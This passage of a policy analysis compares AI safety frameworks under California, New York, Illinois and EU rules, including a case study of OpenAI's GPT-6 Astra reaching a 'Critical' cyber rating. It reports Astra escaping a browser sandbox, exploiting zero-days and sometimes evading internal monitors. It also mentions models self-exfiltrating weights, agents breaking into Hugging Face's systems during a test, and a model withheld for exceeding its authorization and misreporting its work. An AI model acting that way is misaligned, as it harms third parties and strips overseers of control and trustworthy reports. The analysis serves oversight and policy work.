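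People who want governments to set thresholds object first to the companies' conflict of interest. At OpenAI, an internal group of safety leaders makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions. All of them work for or direct an organization that loses money when a model is late. They also object that nobody can compare the results. Microsoft rates a model "Critical", its top level, if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person to make and use a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. OpenAI's nearest equivalent, meaningful help to a novice with a basic technical background, is only "High". A minister who read both companies' reports could easily mistake the same finding for two different levels of danger.

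Governments also have weaknesses as judges of risk. They depend on developers for most of the evidence, and legislators who are lobbied may choose a limit that is too lax and then hard to change. None of the four sets of rules specifies a probability of disaster that developers must stay below, which suggests that governments find choosing one as awkward as companies do.

Harmful manipulation is a useful case because a government has already overruled a developer on whether the risk counts. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. The EU Code lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, so OpenAI addressed it again in the Frontier Governance Framework, but without defining any tiers. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and prefers to monitor for manipulation after release. The regulator could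 put the risk back on the list, but nobody had built a test for it.

Dividing the work seems better than leaving it all to developers or to government. Public authorities would decide which harms count and how unlikely they must be, developers would propose capabilities and tests as proxies for those harms, and an independent body would check that the proxies are sound. The EU comes closest to this, though it doesn't set how unlikely the harms must be. Much of the recent public argument has been about checking. Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute, quoted in KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns*, said that safety "should not be left purely in the hands of the developers" and that independent, government-approved regulators should verify it. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge called independent testing by bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute "critical".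 Neither asked for the government to write the thresholds.

### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" cyber level

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI placed one of its models at the top level of its published scale for the first time. It had warned in August that it might have to do so. The episode is the best available test of whether a threshold works as a commitment.

OpenAI's framework had defined the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in April 2025. A model reaches it if, equipped with tools, it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. Under the framework, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified the safeguards and security controls that would meet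 a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

The 2025 rule was already softer than the original. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of December 2023 barred further work on any model that scored above "high" until safeguards brought the score down to "high" or below. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI can end the halt by specifying a standard, although a separate clause still requires adequate safeguards during development.

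| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI concluded | What it stopped, restarted or released |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It "cannot rule out" that Astra is Critical | Paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | The framework needs to change | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | New requirements are in place | Restarted the large run |
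| 1 September | Astra is Critical, and its safeguards are sufficient | Announced limits on access to advanced cyber abilities |
| 3 September | | Released GPT-6 Astra broadly |

The threshold led OpenAI to act on a result that it could not rule out, without waiting for proof. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company moved Astra into isolated test environments, encrypted the weights and monitored every application in which the model acted on its own. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the monitoring takes about 20 per cent of the computing power used to run the monitored models. The evidence for the designation would have given a company an excuse to ignore its own scale if it had wanted one.

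That evidence is narrower than the definition. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes expert-led tests on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra broke out of the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. It also gained full control of the operating system, starting with an ordinary user's rights, and it found and used two zero-days during the benchmark of 20 recent flaws. These results are alarming, but a browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems. OpenAI's rules allow a "holistic judgment", and here OpenAI chose caution. The same wording would have let a less careful company keep the model at "High".

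It is harder to settle whether OpenAI obeyed the instruction to halt. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the framework as requiring the company to slow development until the right safeguards were in place, which is milder than the framework's text. OpenAI paused only the Astra work that fell short of its new controls, and by 18 August some training and evaluation of the model was running under them. OpenAI can answer that the condition for a halt never held, because it specified those controls on the day it raised the alarm and confirmed the level only on 1 September. But this reading leaves very little of the halt requirement, since the developer can end a halt by announcing a standard it wrote itself. OpenAI was also still working on its promised update to the framework on 18 August, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging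 Face* (2026) reported that most of the document dated back to 2023.

The Hugging Face incident makes it difficult to tell how much the risk threshold influenced OpenAI's response. In July, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's post of 1 September links the two-week training pause to that incident, while its post of 18 August gives both the incident and Astra's possible Critical rating as reasons for slowing down. The threshold alone might have produced a smaller reaction.

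The decision to release depended on the other half of the framework, the judgment that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large, but OpenAI did not say in the announcement what figure would have been too low. If each attempt were independent, an attacker with twenty tries would have about an 83 per cent chance of getting through at least once. The true figure should be much lower, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI has further filters behind the model's own refusals. The framework requires OpenAI to set an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, and publishing those thresholds would let outsiders see how close the decision was.

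In its *Safety overview* (2026) for the launch, OpenAI disclosed that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that the model could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers instructed it to. OpenAI still judged the combined protections good enough, and it initially limited the advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It may well have been right, but the company that built the model also rated its danger, wrote the standard for its safeguards and decided that they met it.

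Another problem, which appeared after the launch, is that OpenAI's framework has no level above "Critical" for more dangerous models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a blog post by thezvi that quotes OpenAI's report on the next models, says the company rated both of them Critical in cybersecurity too. The same gap affects compliance with the EU rules. The third and highest cyber tier in the Frontier Governance Framework uses the Critical definition nearly word for word, so Astra has reached it, but the Code requires a tier that the model has not reached. Unless OpenAI has since added a fourth tier, or has one in the fuller version it gives the AI Office, its tiers no longer meet that requirement.

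The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI designated as its framework under SB 53, bars deployment when the remaining risk is too high but does not require the company to stop development at Tier 3. The "halt" clause appears only in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) describes as including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". California may therefore have no claim against OpenAI if the company ignores that clause.

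Later in September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, for a reason that no capability threshold covers. According to the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and on reporting its work to users. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before its public release. The company's internal safety group and a board committee "may" examine the results. These reviews could protect the public better than a fixed list of capabilities, because they also cover how a model behaves. But it is harder for outsiders to hold the company to them, since they can't tell whether a model has met the bar unless OpenAI publishes it.

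## Mitigations and governance: what a framework must describe

Thresholds are one of ten topics that a framework must cover under SB 53. The other nine concern what a developer does about a dangerous model, who in the company is responsible for it, and how the company handles the model before any customer can use it. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), put in plain words, a large developer must describe how it:

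1. builds national and international standards, and practices the industry agrees on, into its framework;
2. sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tests whether a model has reached them;
3. applies mitigations according to the results of those tests;
4. reviews the tests and the mitigations before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
5. uses outsiders to assess the risks and to check that the mitigations work;
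6. revises the framework, including what prompts a revision and when a change to a model is large enough to need a new model report;
7. protects unreleased weights against theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders;
8. identifies and responds to "critical safety incidents", which the act defines narrowly;
9. makes sure, through internal governance, that its staff carry out these processes;
10. assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight.

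The list covers many topics but requires no particular safeguard. Larkfield's biology filter and its rule against any single employee copying the weights would satisfy topics 3 and 7, but a weaker filter and ordinary password protection for the weights probably would too. Gluck notes that neither California's law nor New York's requires a developer to run any specific test.

Topic 7 applies to weights that the company has not released. A company can sell access to a model for years without handing over its weights, so the clause covers most commercial models for as long as they are in use. Topic 6 lets a developer such as Larkfield decide when a model counts as "substantially modified", as long as it describes how it decides. This decision is important because companies often adjust models after release, and only a new or substantially modified model needs a new model report.

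### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's duty covers the same ten topics as California's. METR considers New York's more detailed, while Gluck calls the two "largely identical" and concludes that both laws mandate "identical written frontier AI frameworks".

METR is right about the text. In the final version, published by the New York State Senate, a framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles the ten topics. California's act does not include those words. Gluck's table omits them from the New York clause, although they were already in the January version of the bill she compared, which is also on the Senate's site. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* also omits them when introducing its list of the topics.

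California's drafting history makes the difference harder to dismiss. An earlier official summary of the bill, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), refers to a safety protocol that "describes in specific detail" the developer's testing procedures. Legislators later replaced this with a framework that "describes how" the developer "approaches" the required topics. Courts often treat the deletion of words from a bill as a sign that the legislature did not want them, so California's attorney general would struggle to argue that the act requires detail anyway. New York's attorney general, by contrast, can seek a penalty when a developer fails to publish a "compliant document", and a framework with too little detail arguably doesn't comply.

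Under topic 5, for example, Larkfield could write in California that it "works with outside experts where appropriate". In New York it should probably add which risks the experts assess, at what stage, and what access they have to the model. The words "in detail" also make a vague capability threshold riskier in New York than in California. But nobody has yet defined them, and until the state's regulator or a court does, Larkfield's lawyers will have to guess what they require.

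Gluck is right that the subjects are the same, so Larkfield can write one document for both states. If it does, it has a reason to write to New York's more detailed standard, which would give Californians the extra detail too.

On this point, the Illinois General Assembly repeated California's wording, including "describes how" and "approaches", rather than following New York. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* nevertheless describes the act as modelled in significant part on both earlier laws. Besides the yearly audit, the version the state senate passed requires developers to publish the risk summaries in their model reports in a machine-readable format, so that outsiders can check claims more easily.

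California protects employees who work on safety incidents if they report dangers, and it requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) adds that the company must update the employee monthly on its investigation. New York's RAISE Act has no equivalent to these provisions, as Gluck points out.

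### Describing a practice and having one

A duty to describe a practice requires a company to give an accurate account of what it does, while a duty to have a practice requires it to meet a standard, usually one that somebody else set. Suppose Larkfield keeps its weights on a server that any of its 200 engineers can open with a password. Larkfield could comply with a duty to describe its security by publishing that fact, but the same disclosure would show that it had breached a duty to have adequate security.

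The topics in the three state laws belong almost entirely to the first kind of duty. The California Assembly committee that examined SB 53 wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. The word "whether" suggests that a developer may answer no.

The act is a little stricter than that. It requires the developer to describe "how" it approaches each topic, defines a framework as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and requires the developer to implement the framework. If Larkfield answered "we do nothing" ten times, its document would contain no protocols and nothing to implement, so the attorney general could reasonably say that it was not a framework. But a single negative answer seems to comply. Larkfield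 could write that it does not use outside assessors because it considers its own staff better qualified, and that would describe its approach to topic 5.

A developer must comply with the framework it publishes, so the measures it describes become obligations, but it could have chosen to describe weaker ones.

There is a decent case for requiring companies to describe their safety practices rather than prescribing those practices by law. As with thresholds, a legislature that writes a specific practice into statute may choose the wrong one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that critics called the shutdown requirement in the vetoed SB 1047 technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. When companies must describe what they do, regulators can compare several approaches before they settle on one.

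That argument depends on somebody eventually comparing the descriptions and acting on them. Under SB 53, a developer faces no consequence for candidly describing poor practice. California's legislature seems to have understood this. It wrote in the act's findings that collective safety will depend in part on "frontier developers taking due care", but it did not make due care a requirement.

The states do impose some duties of the stronger kind. Developers must report critical safety incidents, review their frameworks every year and refrain from materially false statements about catastrophic risk. These duties require developers to keep providing up-to-date information, but none of them sets how safe a model must be before release or how hard it must be to steal.

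European law works almost the other way round, because the AI Act itself requires the practices and only the voluntary EU Code requires a framework. Meta did not sign the Code, so it must follow the practices but does not have to produce that particular document. In California, a large developer must publish a framework but has wide freedom over its practices. An international minimum standard that only required developers to publish a framework would follow the American approach and leave out the practices that European law requires.

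### What signatories of the EU Code must do

The Code also requires signatories to describe, among other things, how they divide responsibility for risk within the company. They then have to do much more, as METR's summary shows.

| Subject | What a framework must describe under the state laws | What a signatory of the EU Code commits to do |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for release | How the developer applies mitigations and reviews them before release | Mitigate the risks, and justify to the AI Office why those that remain are acceptable |
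| Model weights | Cybersecurity practices for unreleased weights | Set a security goal against stated threat actors and take measures adequate to meet it |
| Outside assessment | How the developer uses third parties | Engage independent evaluators for new models, with an exception for models that are similarly safe or safer |
| Governance | Practices that ensure staff carry out the framework | Allocate responsibility, provide resources and promote a healthy risk culture |
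| Updates | What triggers an update, with a review at least yearly | Implement the framework and update it as appropriate |

The difference is clearest in the entry on weights. A signatory must name the kinds of attacker it intends to keep out, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. The Code counts the model itself as a possible insider, since a model might copy its own weights to another computer ("self-exfiltration"). SB 53 refers to "internal or external parties", which probably does not include a model. The signatory's security measures must be good enough to keep out the attackers it names, and they may be stricter for models further along in development. Larkfield's shared password would fail even the minimum, because one dishonest engineer could steal the weights.

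However, the minimum does not include foreign intelligence services, which are the attackers most likely to succeed and possibly the ones with the most to gain. A signatory can add them to its goal but does not have to.

Signatories should engage independent evaluators for each new frontier model, and at least every six months after that for their most capable ones. The evaluators need adequate access, time, staff and computing power. METR mentions a recommended minimum of twenty business days with the model before release. Access may include the model's written reasoning, its internal numerical states and a "helpful only" version with few or no built-in refusals. Without that version, an evaluator who gets a refusal can't tell whether the model lacks a dangerous skill or is declining to use it. Signatories can limit this access to protect the model's security.

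One exception is that a signatory need not engage an outside evaluator for a new model that counts as "similarly safe or safer". This is sensible for minor updates, since an evaluator would learn little from testing nearly the same model again. But it also means that someone, probably the developer, has to judge the new model's safety before outsiders see it. Even so, the Code presumes that outsiders will test the model. In the three states, a developer must state in its model report to what extent it involved third-party evaluators, and it may lawfully report that it involved none.

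The governance measures address the risk that a company appoints a head of safety without giving that person the resources to do the job. The Code distinguishes responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting the work, monitoring it and providing assurance. The people who hold these responsibilities must have appropriate staff, money, computing power and information. Under the Code, the AI Office could ask whether Larkfield's head of safety had the budget to recruit sixty science graduates for the biology exercise or only fifteen. A Californian framework must describe governance practices, but it need not give a budget or a headcount.

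"Risk culture" is the vaguest of these commitments. METR's examples include letting staff openly challenge decisions about risk, keeping channels for raising concerns, and giving risk staff independence and incentives to estimate risk correctly. Although a regulator cannot measure a culture, it can check parts of it, such as whether Larkfield pays its head of safety a bonus when a model ships on time, and whether the company tells its workers about its whistleblower policy every year, as signatories commit to do.

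The Code's stronger duties depend heavily on words such as "appropriate" and "adequate". A developer in California knows roughly what it has to write, but a signatory in Europe cannot be sure that its security is adequate until the AI Office assesses it. The AI Office has only recently gained enforcement powers, so companies have little to guide them. The Code's duties would probably still do more for safety than a requirement to describe mitigations, but they need a regulator with technical staff, which many countries that might adopt an international minimum standard do not have.

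### Risk before release: the July 2026 incident

The harm that OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July 2026 came from a test, so rules that apply only once a model is on sale would not have covered it. Of the four regimes, only California's and the EU's applied at the time, and the AI Office could not yet enforce the EU's. The New York and Illinois laws contain the same relevant clauses as California's.

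SB 53 does not require a model report for internal use. The requirement applies when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party, and the definition excludes sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it. The Future of Privacy Forum writes that SB 53 "focuses on deployment-stage obligations", which is true of the model report but too broad for the framework. The act defines catastrophic risk as risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, and topic 10 requires the framework to address risks from internal use, including those from a model that circumvents oversight.

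It is uncertain whether an evaluation counts as "internal use." OpenAI was running the agents itself, within its own operations, which is internal use in the ordinary sense. But the act's definition of catastrophic risk lists "development" and "use" separately, and topic 10 mentions only use. A company could argue that testing a model is part of developing it, and that topic 10 is about putting a model to work, for instance to write the company's software. Counting evaluations as internal use is the better reading, because a model is most likely to surprise its developer while the developer is still finding out what it can do. Topic 3 also supports this reading, since it covers mitigations for catastrophic risk in general, including risk from development.

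An intrusion into a company that hosts AI models could cause harm far below SB 53's thresholds for a catastrophe. But a framework must address the risk of a catastrophe whether or not one has happened, and the act lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight as one way a catastrophe could arise. Before July, a developer might have argued that a catastrophe arising from a test was not foreseeable. That would be much harder to argue now.

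The California text fits worst on Topic 8, responding to critical safety incidents. Most of the act's incident categories require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, except in evaluations designed to provoke that behaviour. If an agent broke into another company's servers without injuring anyone or deceiving anyone at its own company, the break-in would not qualify as a critical safety incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's explanation includes loss of control that causes major property damage, but the enacted text does not. According to the Assembly committee, legislators had responded to the bill's opponents by narrowing some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. A developer could therefore publish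 a complete section on critical safety incidents that contained no procedure for an event like the one in July.

The EU Code fits the harm better. Its systemic risks include cyber offence and loss of control, with no minimum number of deaths, and signatories must report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. Its weakness is which models it covers. METR quotes the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. METR also treats the Act as binding on companies whose model "is or will be deployed in the EU". On that reading, the Act would cover a model during testing if the company plans to deploy it in the EU, but might never cover a purely experimental model.

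Of the rules that applied in July, SB 53 most clearly required a framework to cover risk before release. It required OpenAI to describe how it managed that risk, but not to keep the agents in an isolated environment or to be able to stop them. SB 1047 would have come closer by requiring developers to have cybersecurity protections and a full shutdown capability before they began training a model.

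Legislators could close part of the gap with small wording changes in an international text. Topic 10 could refer to "development, testing and internal use", and topic 8 could include any unauthorized access by a model to someone else's systems. Larkfield would then have to describe how it confines an agent during a test and what it does if the agent gets out. A duty to describe confinement would not ensure that it works, so the text would also need to require effective confinement.

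A developer's risk assessments of its internal use are also less public than its framework. Under SB 53, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any" such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies. New York and Illinois allow a different schedule only if the state agency agrees. The word "any" suggests that a developer that has made no assessment has nothing to send. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have made these assessments public, but according to the Assembly committee, legislators removed that requirement and made the summaries confidential.

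## Who gets to read the framework

California and New York require large developers to publish their frameworks for anyone to read. Signatories of the EU Code have to give the full text only to the AI Office, and the public may get a summary or nothing. An international minimum standard that only required "publication" would therefore hide a disagreement about who should be able to read the framework.

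### What each rule requires

Under SB 53, which AGORA reproduces in full, a large developer must "clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework on its website. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same words. Both laws allow redactions only where "necessary" to protect the developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. The published version must describe what kind of information is missing and why, as far as possible without revealing the secret. The developer must keep the missing text for five years.

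Larkfield could black out the list of laboratory techniques that its biology filter looks for, with a note that it had removed filter criteria to protect public safety. It could not black out its 20 per cent line just because the sales staff found it awkward. But neither act requires Larkfield to send the state the unredacted text. The five-year rule preserves evidence for an investigation, but someone outside the company would first have to suspect an improper redaction.

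The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) makes a regulator, the AI Office, the main reader of a company's framework. Under Measure 1.4, a signatory must give the AI Office unredacted access within five business days of confirming the framework, which it does by completing its own internal approvals. It must also confirm the framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. For example, a company that confirmed its framework on Monday 1 June would have to give the AI Office access by 8 June and could release the model from 15 June. The AI Office must keep the framework confidential under Article 78 of the AI Act.

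Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish a summarised version of the framework for everyone else, "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They can leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards if published, and "sensitive commercial information", which is probably a wider category than trade secrets. They need not publish a summary if all their models count as similarly safe or safer.

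| | California and New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the full text | No duty to send it to anyone | The AI Office |
| What the public gets | The framework, with redactions | A summary, if needed to assess or mitigate systemic risk |
| Explaining what is missing | Describe the kind of redaction and the reason | No duty |
| Keeping the full text | Five years for redacted passages | No stated period for the framework; ten years for documents on each model |
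| Changes | Publish the new version and the reasons within 30 days | Send the new version and a changelog to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it |

The European rule on summaries depends on the word "necessary", and the Code does not specify who decides what is necessary. In practice the signatory decides first. It could argue that a public summary is never necessary, because the AI Office already has the whole document. But outside researchers find mistakes that companies and regulators miss, and the Code's recitals recognise the importance of engaging civil society and academics in understanding what models do. The recitals also require signatories to interpret each measure in light of its purpose. That favours publication, but a company could still reasonably argue for the narrow view.

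A weakness of California's rule is that a developer can release a model before publishing a change to its framework. If Larkfield raised its biology threshold on 1 June and released a model the next day, it would have until 1 July to publish the new threshold and its reasons, so the public might not see the change until four weeks after the release. The model report, due at release, might reveal the change to a careful reader. In Europe the AI Office would have the new version before the release, though the public might never see it.

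California also has no official list of the companies that owe a framework, so a missing one is hard to notice. Gluck points out that New York's new office must publish the names of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, so anyone could check whether each has published a framework. METR notes that from 2028 a large developer in Illinois must publish a summary of its yearly audit and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving the report, and that state officials may ask to see the original.

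### What companies have published under the rules

Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), the company was the first major AI developer to set out how it would comply. xAI published its SB 53 framework on 30 December. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework came out in May 2026, according to the news site TensorFeed. If that date is right, OpenAI presumably used its older Preparedness Framework to meet the law's requirement until then. Google DeepMind and Meta had also published fuller frameworks by July.

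A published framework can still be hard to use. In early January a reader complained online that Anthropic's framework was hard to download and that its text could not be copied. Anthropic had put it on a portal for compliance documents, which displayed the pages as images. The portal also loaded an ordinary PDF in the background, and someone soon posted a link to a copy. The portal's software may have displayed the pages this way by default, but Anthropic had offered its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy as a plain PDF.

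A framework published as page images is public, but a researcher needs text to compare two versions line by line or to search six frameworks for the word "halt", and a blind reader needs it to use a screen reader. It is unclear whether page images meet SB 53's requirement to publish "clearly and conspicuously", because those words seem to concern whether people can find and read a document, and the law does not mention file formats. SB 53 also does not require developers to keep old versions online after a revision. An international minimum standard could fix both problems with one sentence requiring a searchable, downloadable file and an archive of earlier versions.

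Nobody seems to have counted the redactions across these documents, and a count might mislead. A developer must explain a redaction only when it removes something from a document it publishes. If Larkfield writes a detailed manual for its staff and a separate ten-page framework for its website, the framework needs no redactions, and readers learn nothing about what the manual contains. California's attorney general could object if Larkfield ran its safety work from the manual, since the framework is supposed to contain the company's protocols, but would need to see the manual to prove it.

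The European summaries are even harder to trace. The Code does not create a public register or set a date by which a summary must appear. If a signatory's website has no summary, there are at least three possible explanations: the company decided that none was necessary, it relied on the exemption for safer models, or it has no model that the safety chapter covers. OpenAI's framework is the clearest example of a public document that serves both the EU and California. For companies under both sets of rules, the American duty is probably the main reason they publish, because a developer that has already published a framework in California gains little by withholding a summary in Europe.

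Companies outside the American rules have no such reason to publish. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Two of the 21, Mistral and IBM, are among the eight companies that, by METR's count, signed the Seoul commitments but never published a framework. If Mistral has a model above the EU's compute threshold, it must now give the AI Office a framework. The office may already have one, but the public could not tell, even though Mistral promised at Seoul to publish its framework.

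### How publication is supposed to work

California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that greater transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust". The argument comes largely from an expert group that Governor Newsom convened in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the group produced, did not endorse any bill. It describes "systemic opacity" in the industry and recommends an approach it calls "trust but verify": because companies know the most about their models, the state should require them to publish what they know, and independent checks should then test it.

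Of all the readers of published frameworks, legislators have most clearly acted on them. California's legislature justified its bill requiring frameworks partly by pointing to those that companies already published. Anthropic endorsed the bill partly because it would "formalize practices" that the company and many of its rivals already followed. Without those published examples, the legislature would have had to invent the requirement, and opponents could have called it unworkable.

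Researchers have also used the documents heavily. METR's comparison of frameworks and AI Lab Watch's criticism of OpenAI both relied on public texts. It is much less clear whether such criticism changes what companies do. According to the Future of Life Institute, four leading developers weakened their pause commitments while under close public scrutiny.

The harms in SB 53 fall mostly on people who are not customers, which weakens customers' incentive to compare developers and prefer the safer one, as they are supposed to. A hospital could read two frameworks before choosing a model, but if Larkfield's model helps someone release a pathogen, the hospital that bought it suffers no more than its neighbours. Its purchasing department will care more about price, accuracy and patient privacy. Cohere's framework for its business customers covers malware and discrimination, which suggests what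 such buyers ask about. There is little sign that any of them has switched supplier over a catastrophic risk threshold.

Publication gives employees a public commitment to cite when their company breaks its own rules. Suppose an engineer at Larkfield knows that the biology test used fifteen graduates, although the framework promises sixty. METR explains that under California law the engineer can report a breach of the published framework to the authorities and is protected against retaliation. A breach of an unpublished manual would be harder to describe as a breach of SB 53. How often employees make such reports is not yet known. From 1 January 2027, California's attorney general must publish yearly anonymised figures on reports from staff who work on safety incidents, and these should provide the first evidence.

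Courts and rival firms are also potential readers. A fixed public text gives a prosecutor something to compare with a company's conduct, and both states forbid large developers to make materially false statements about their compliance. This use is mostly untested. Rivals clearly read one another's frameworks, since the documents share so much of their structure. A company can learn a better test from a competitor's framework, but it can just as easily learn how little it needs to promise.

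SB 53 adopted only part of the expert group's argument. Bommasani and colleagues treated publication as a first step, to be combined with third-party evaluation and whistleblower protection. The law protects whistleblowers, but a developer can comply without any outside evaluation.

### The UK's modern slavery statements

The UK has tested a duty to publish for longer. Section 54 of the Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires businesses that operate in the UK and have a turnover of at least £36 million to publish an annual statement of the steps they have taken to keep slavery and human trafficking out of their operations and supply chains. The idea was that consumers, investors and campaigners would read the statements and put pressure on companies that did little. As with California's framework, the law does not set a standard for the steps themselves, and a company can comply by stating that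 it has taken none.

When Frank Field, Maria Miller and Elizabeth Butler-Sloss reviewed the Act for the government in 2019, they reported an estimate that around 40 per cent of eligible companies were not complying at all. They found that others treated the statement as a formality. The home secretary could ask a court to order a company to publish, but had never done so. The reviewers' recommendations included removing the option for companies to report that they had taken no steps.

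Companies under closer watch did better only at producing a statement. In 2022 the Financial Reporting Council, the UK's accounting and audit regulator, published a study of a sample of 100 listed companies. About one in ten had no statement, and only about a third of the rest, or roughly 30 companies, had written one that was clear and easy to read.

The 40 per cent figure is probably a bad forecast for AI. The British duty covers thousands of businesses, many of them obscure, whereas SB 53 covers a handful of famous ones, and a breach can lead to a fine. The study of listed companies is the closer comparison, and it suggests that nearly all large frontier developers will publish something but that much of it will be hard to use. California's experience so far fits the prediction about publication. How usable the documents are will depend on whether somebody with authority reads them and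 sends back the bad ones, which the UK's law did not provide for.

### Security, vagueness and free speech

Some of what a good framework contains would help an attacker. A description of how Larkfield's filter recognises a dangerous request would also help people get past it, and the security section could show a thief which routes in are protected. Rivals might learn about unreleased models from the tests a company plans. These worries justify some redaction, but they don't apply to most of the document. Knowing that Larkfield acts at a 20 per cent improvement, or that its chief executive makes the final decision, would not help a terrorist. The harder problem is that the developer decides what to remove, and public readers can't judge a redaction without seeing the missing text, as a regulator with the full version can. This is a strong reason for a floor to combine the two models, with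 a redacted version for the public and an unredacted one for an authority. None of the four regimes requires both, although a company that is subject to SB 53 and has signed the EU Code ends up providing both.

A more serious objection to publication is that it encourages vague writing, which redaction does not fix. Once a published framework is binding, a company risks violating every precise promise in it, so its lawyers will prefer "appropriate" to a number. TensorFeed describes how the leading developers now keep two documents, a voluntary policy that they can revise at will and a framework written for the statutes. Anthropic made this split explicit in December 2025, and OpenAI's instruction to halt development appears only in its voluntary document. The legal duty may therefore have led developers to move their boldest commitments into documents that the law does not enforce.

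Some frameworks were vague before the law required companies to publish them. xAI released its loosely worded framework in August 2025, before SB 53 became law, and fear of Californian fines does not explain why some Seoul signatories wrote no thresholds at all. Legal risk is therefore only one cause of vague writing, and New York's requirement to describe practices "in detail" encourages companies to be more specific. Confidential submission may also help, since a company might give the AI Office a figure that it would never publish. Only the AI Office can know whether companies are in fact more candid with it.

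The First Amendment limits what American law can require companies to publish, however well the duty is drafted, because it restricts the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the social media company X challenged a 2022 California law that required large platforms to report to the attorney general twice a year on, among other things, whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. In September 2024 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, held that this part of the law probably violated the First Amendment. The judges reasoned that it made companies express views on contested political questions, so the state had to show that the law was narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose, which it probably could not do. California later agreed in a settlement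 not to enforce those provisions.

Courts apply a less strict test when a law requires a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its own products or services. A developer challenging the framework duty would say that information about "catastrophic risk" is neither. Experts disagree about how likely catastrophes are, and a company that thinks the danger is exaggerated must still publish protocols for managing it. The same court gave this argument some support in August 2024, when it held in *NetChoice v. Bonta* that California probably could not make online businesses report on the risk that their services would expose children to harmful content.

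The state answers that a framework describes engineering and management. Larkfield has to explain how it tests models and who can copy the weights, and it can add that it considers the law foolish. Much of the risk also concerns what a model does, such as breaking into a computer, which is further from protected speech than a social media post. The state's argument looks like the better one for most of the ten topics, but it is weakest where a company must assess the danger of information that its model provides. Ninth Circuit decisions also do not bind the federal courts in New York or Illinois, so courts could rule differently on the three state laws.

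Harmful manipulation, which the state laws omit, would be the hardest subject to add to an American duty to publish. Larkfield would have to explain publicly how it distinguishes manipulating voters from persuading them, which is very close to what California asked of X. A treaty could not solve this problem, because treaties are also subject to the Constitution. An international text could leave manipulation out of the published minimum and let Europe keep requiring companies to address it.

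## What published frameworks commit their authors to

A published framework helps outsiders only if its promises are specific enough that a reader can tell from the text what the company will do in a given situation, and can tell later whether the company did it. Few of the promises in today's frameworks meet both conditions.

### One promise, written two ways

Suppose Larkfield's framework contained this sentence: "Larkfield will evaluate its models for biological risk as appropriate and may apply additional safeguards where it identifies significant uplift." (Uplift is the field's word for the extra help a model gives a person.) A specific version would be longer:

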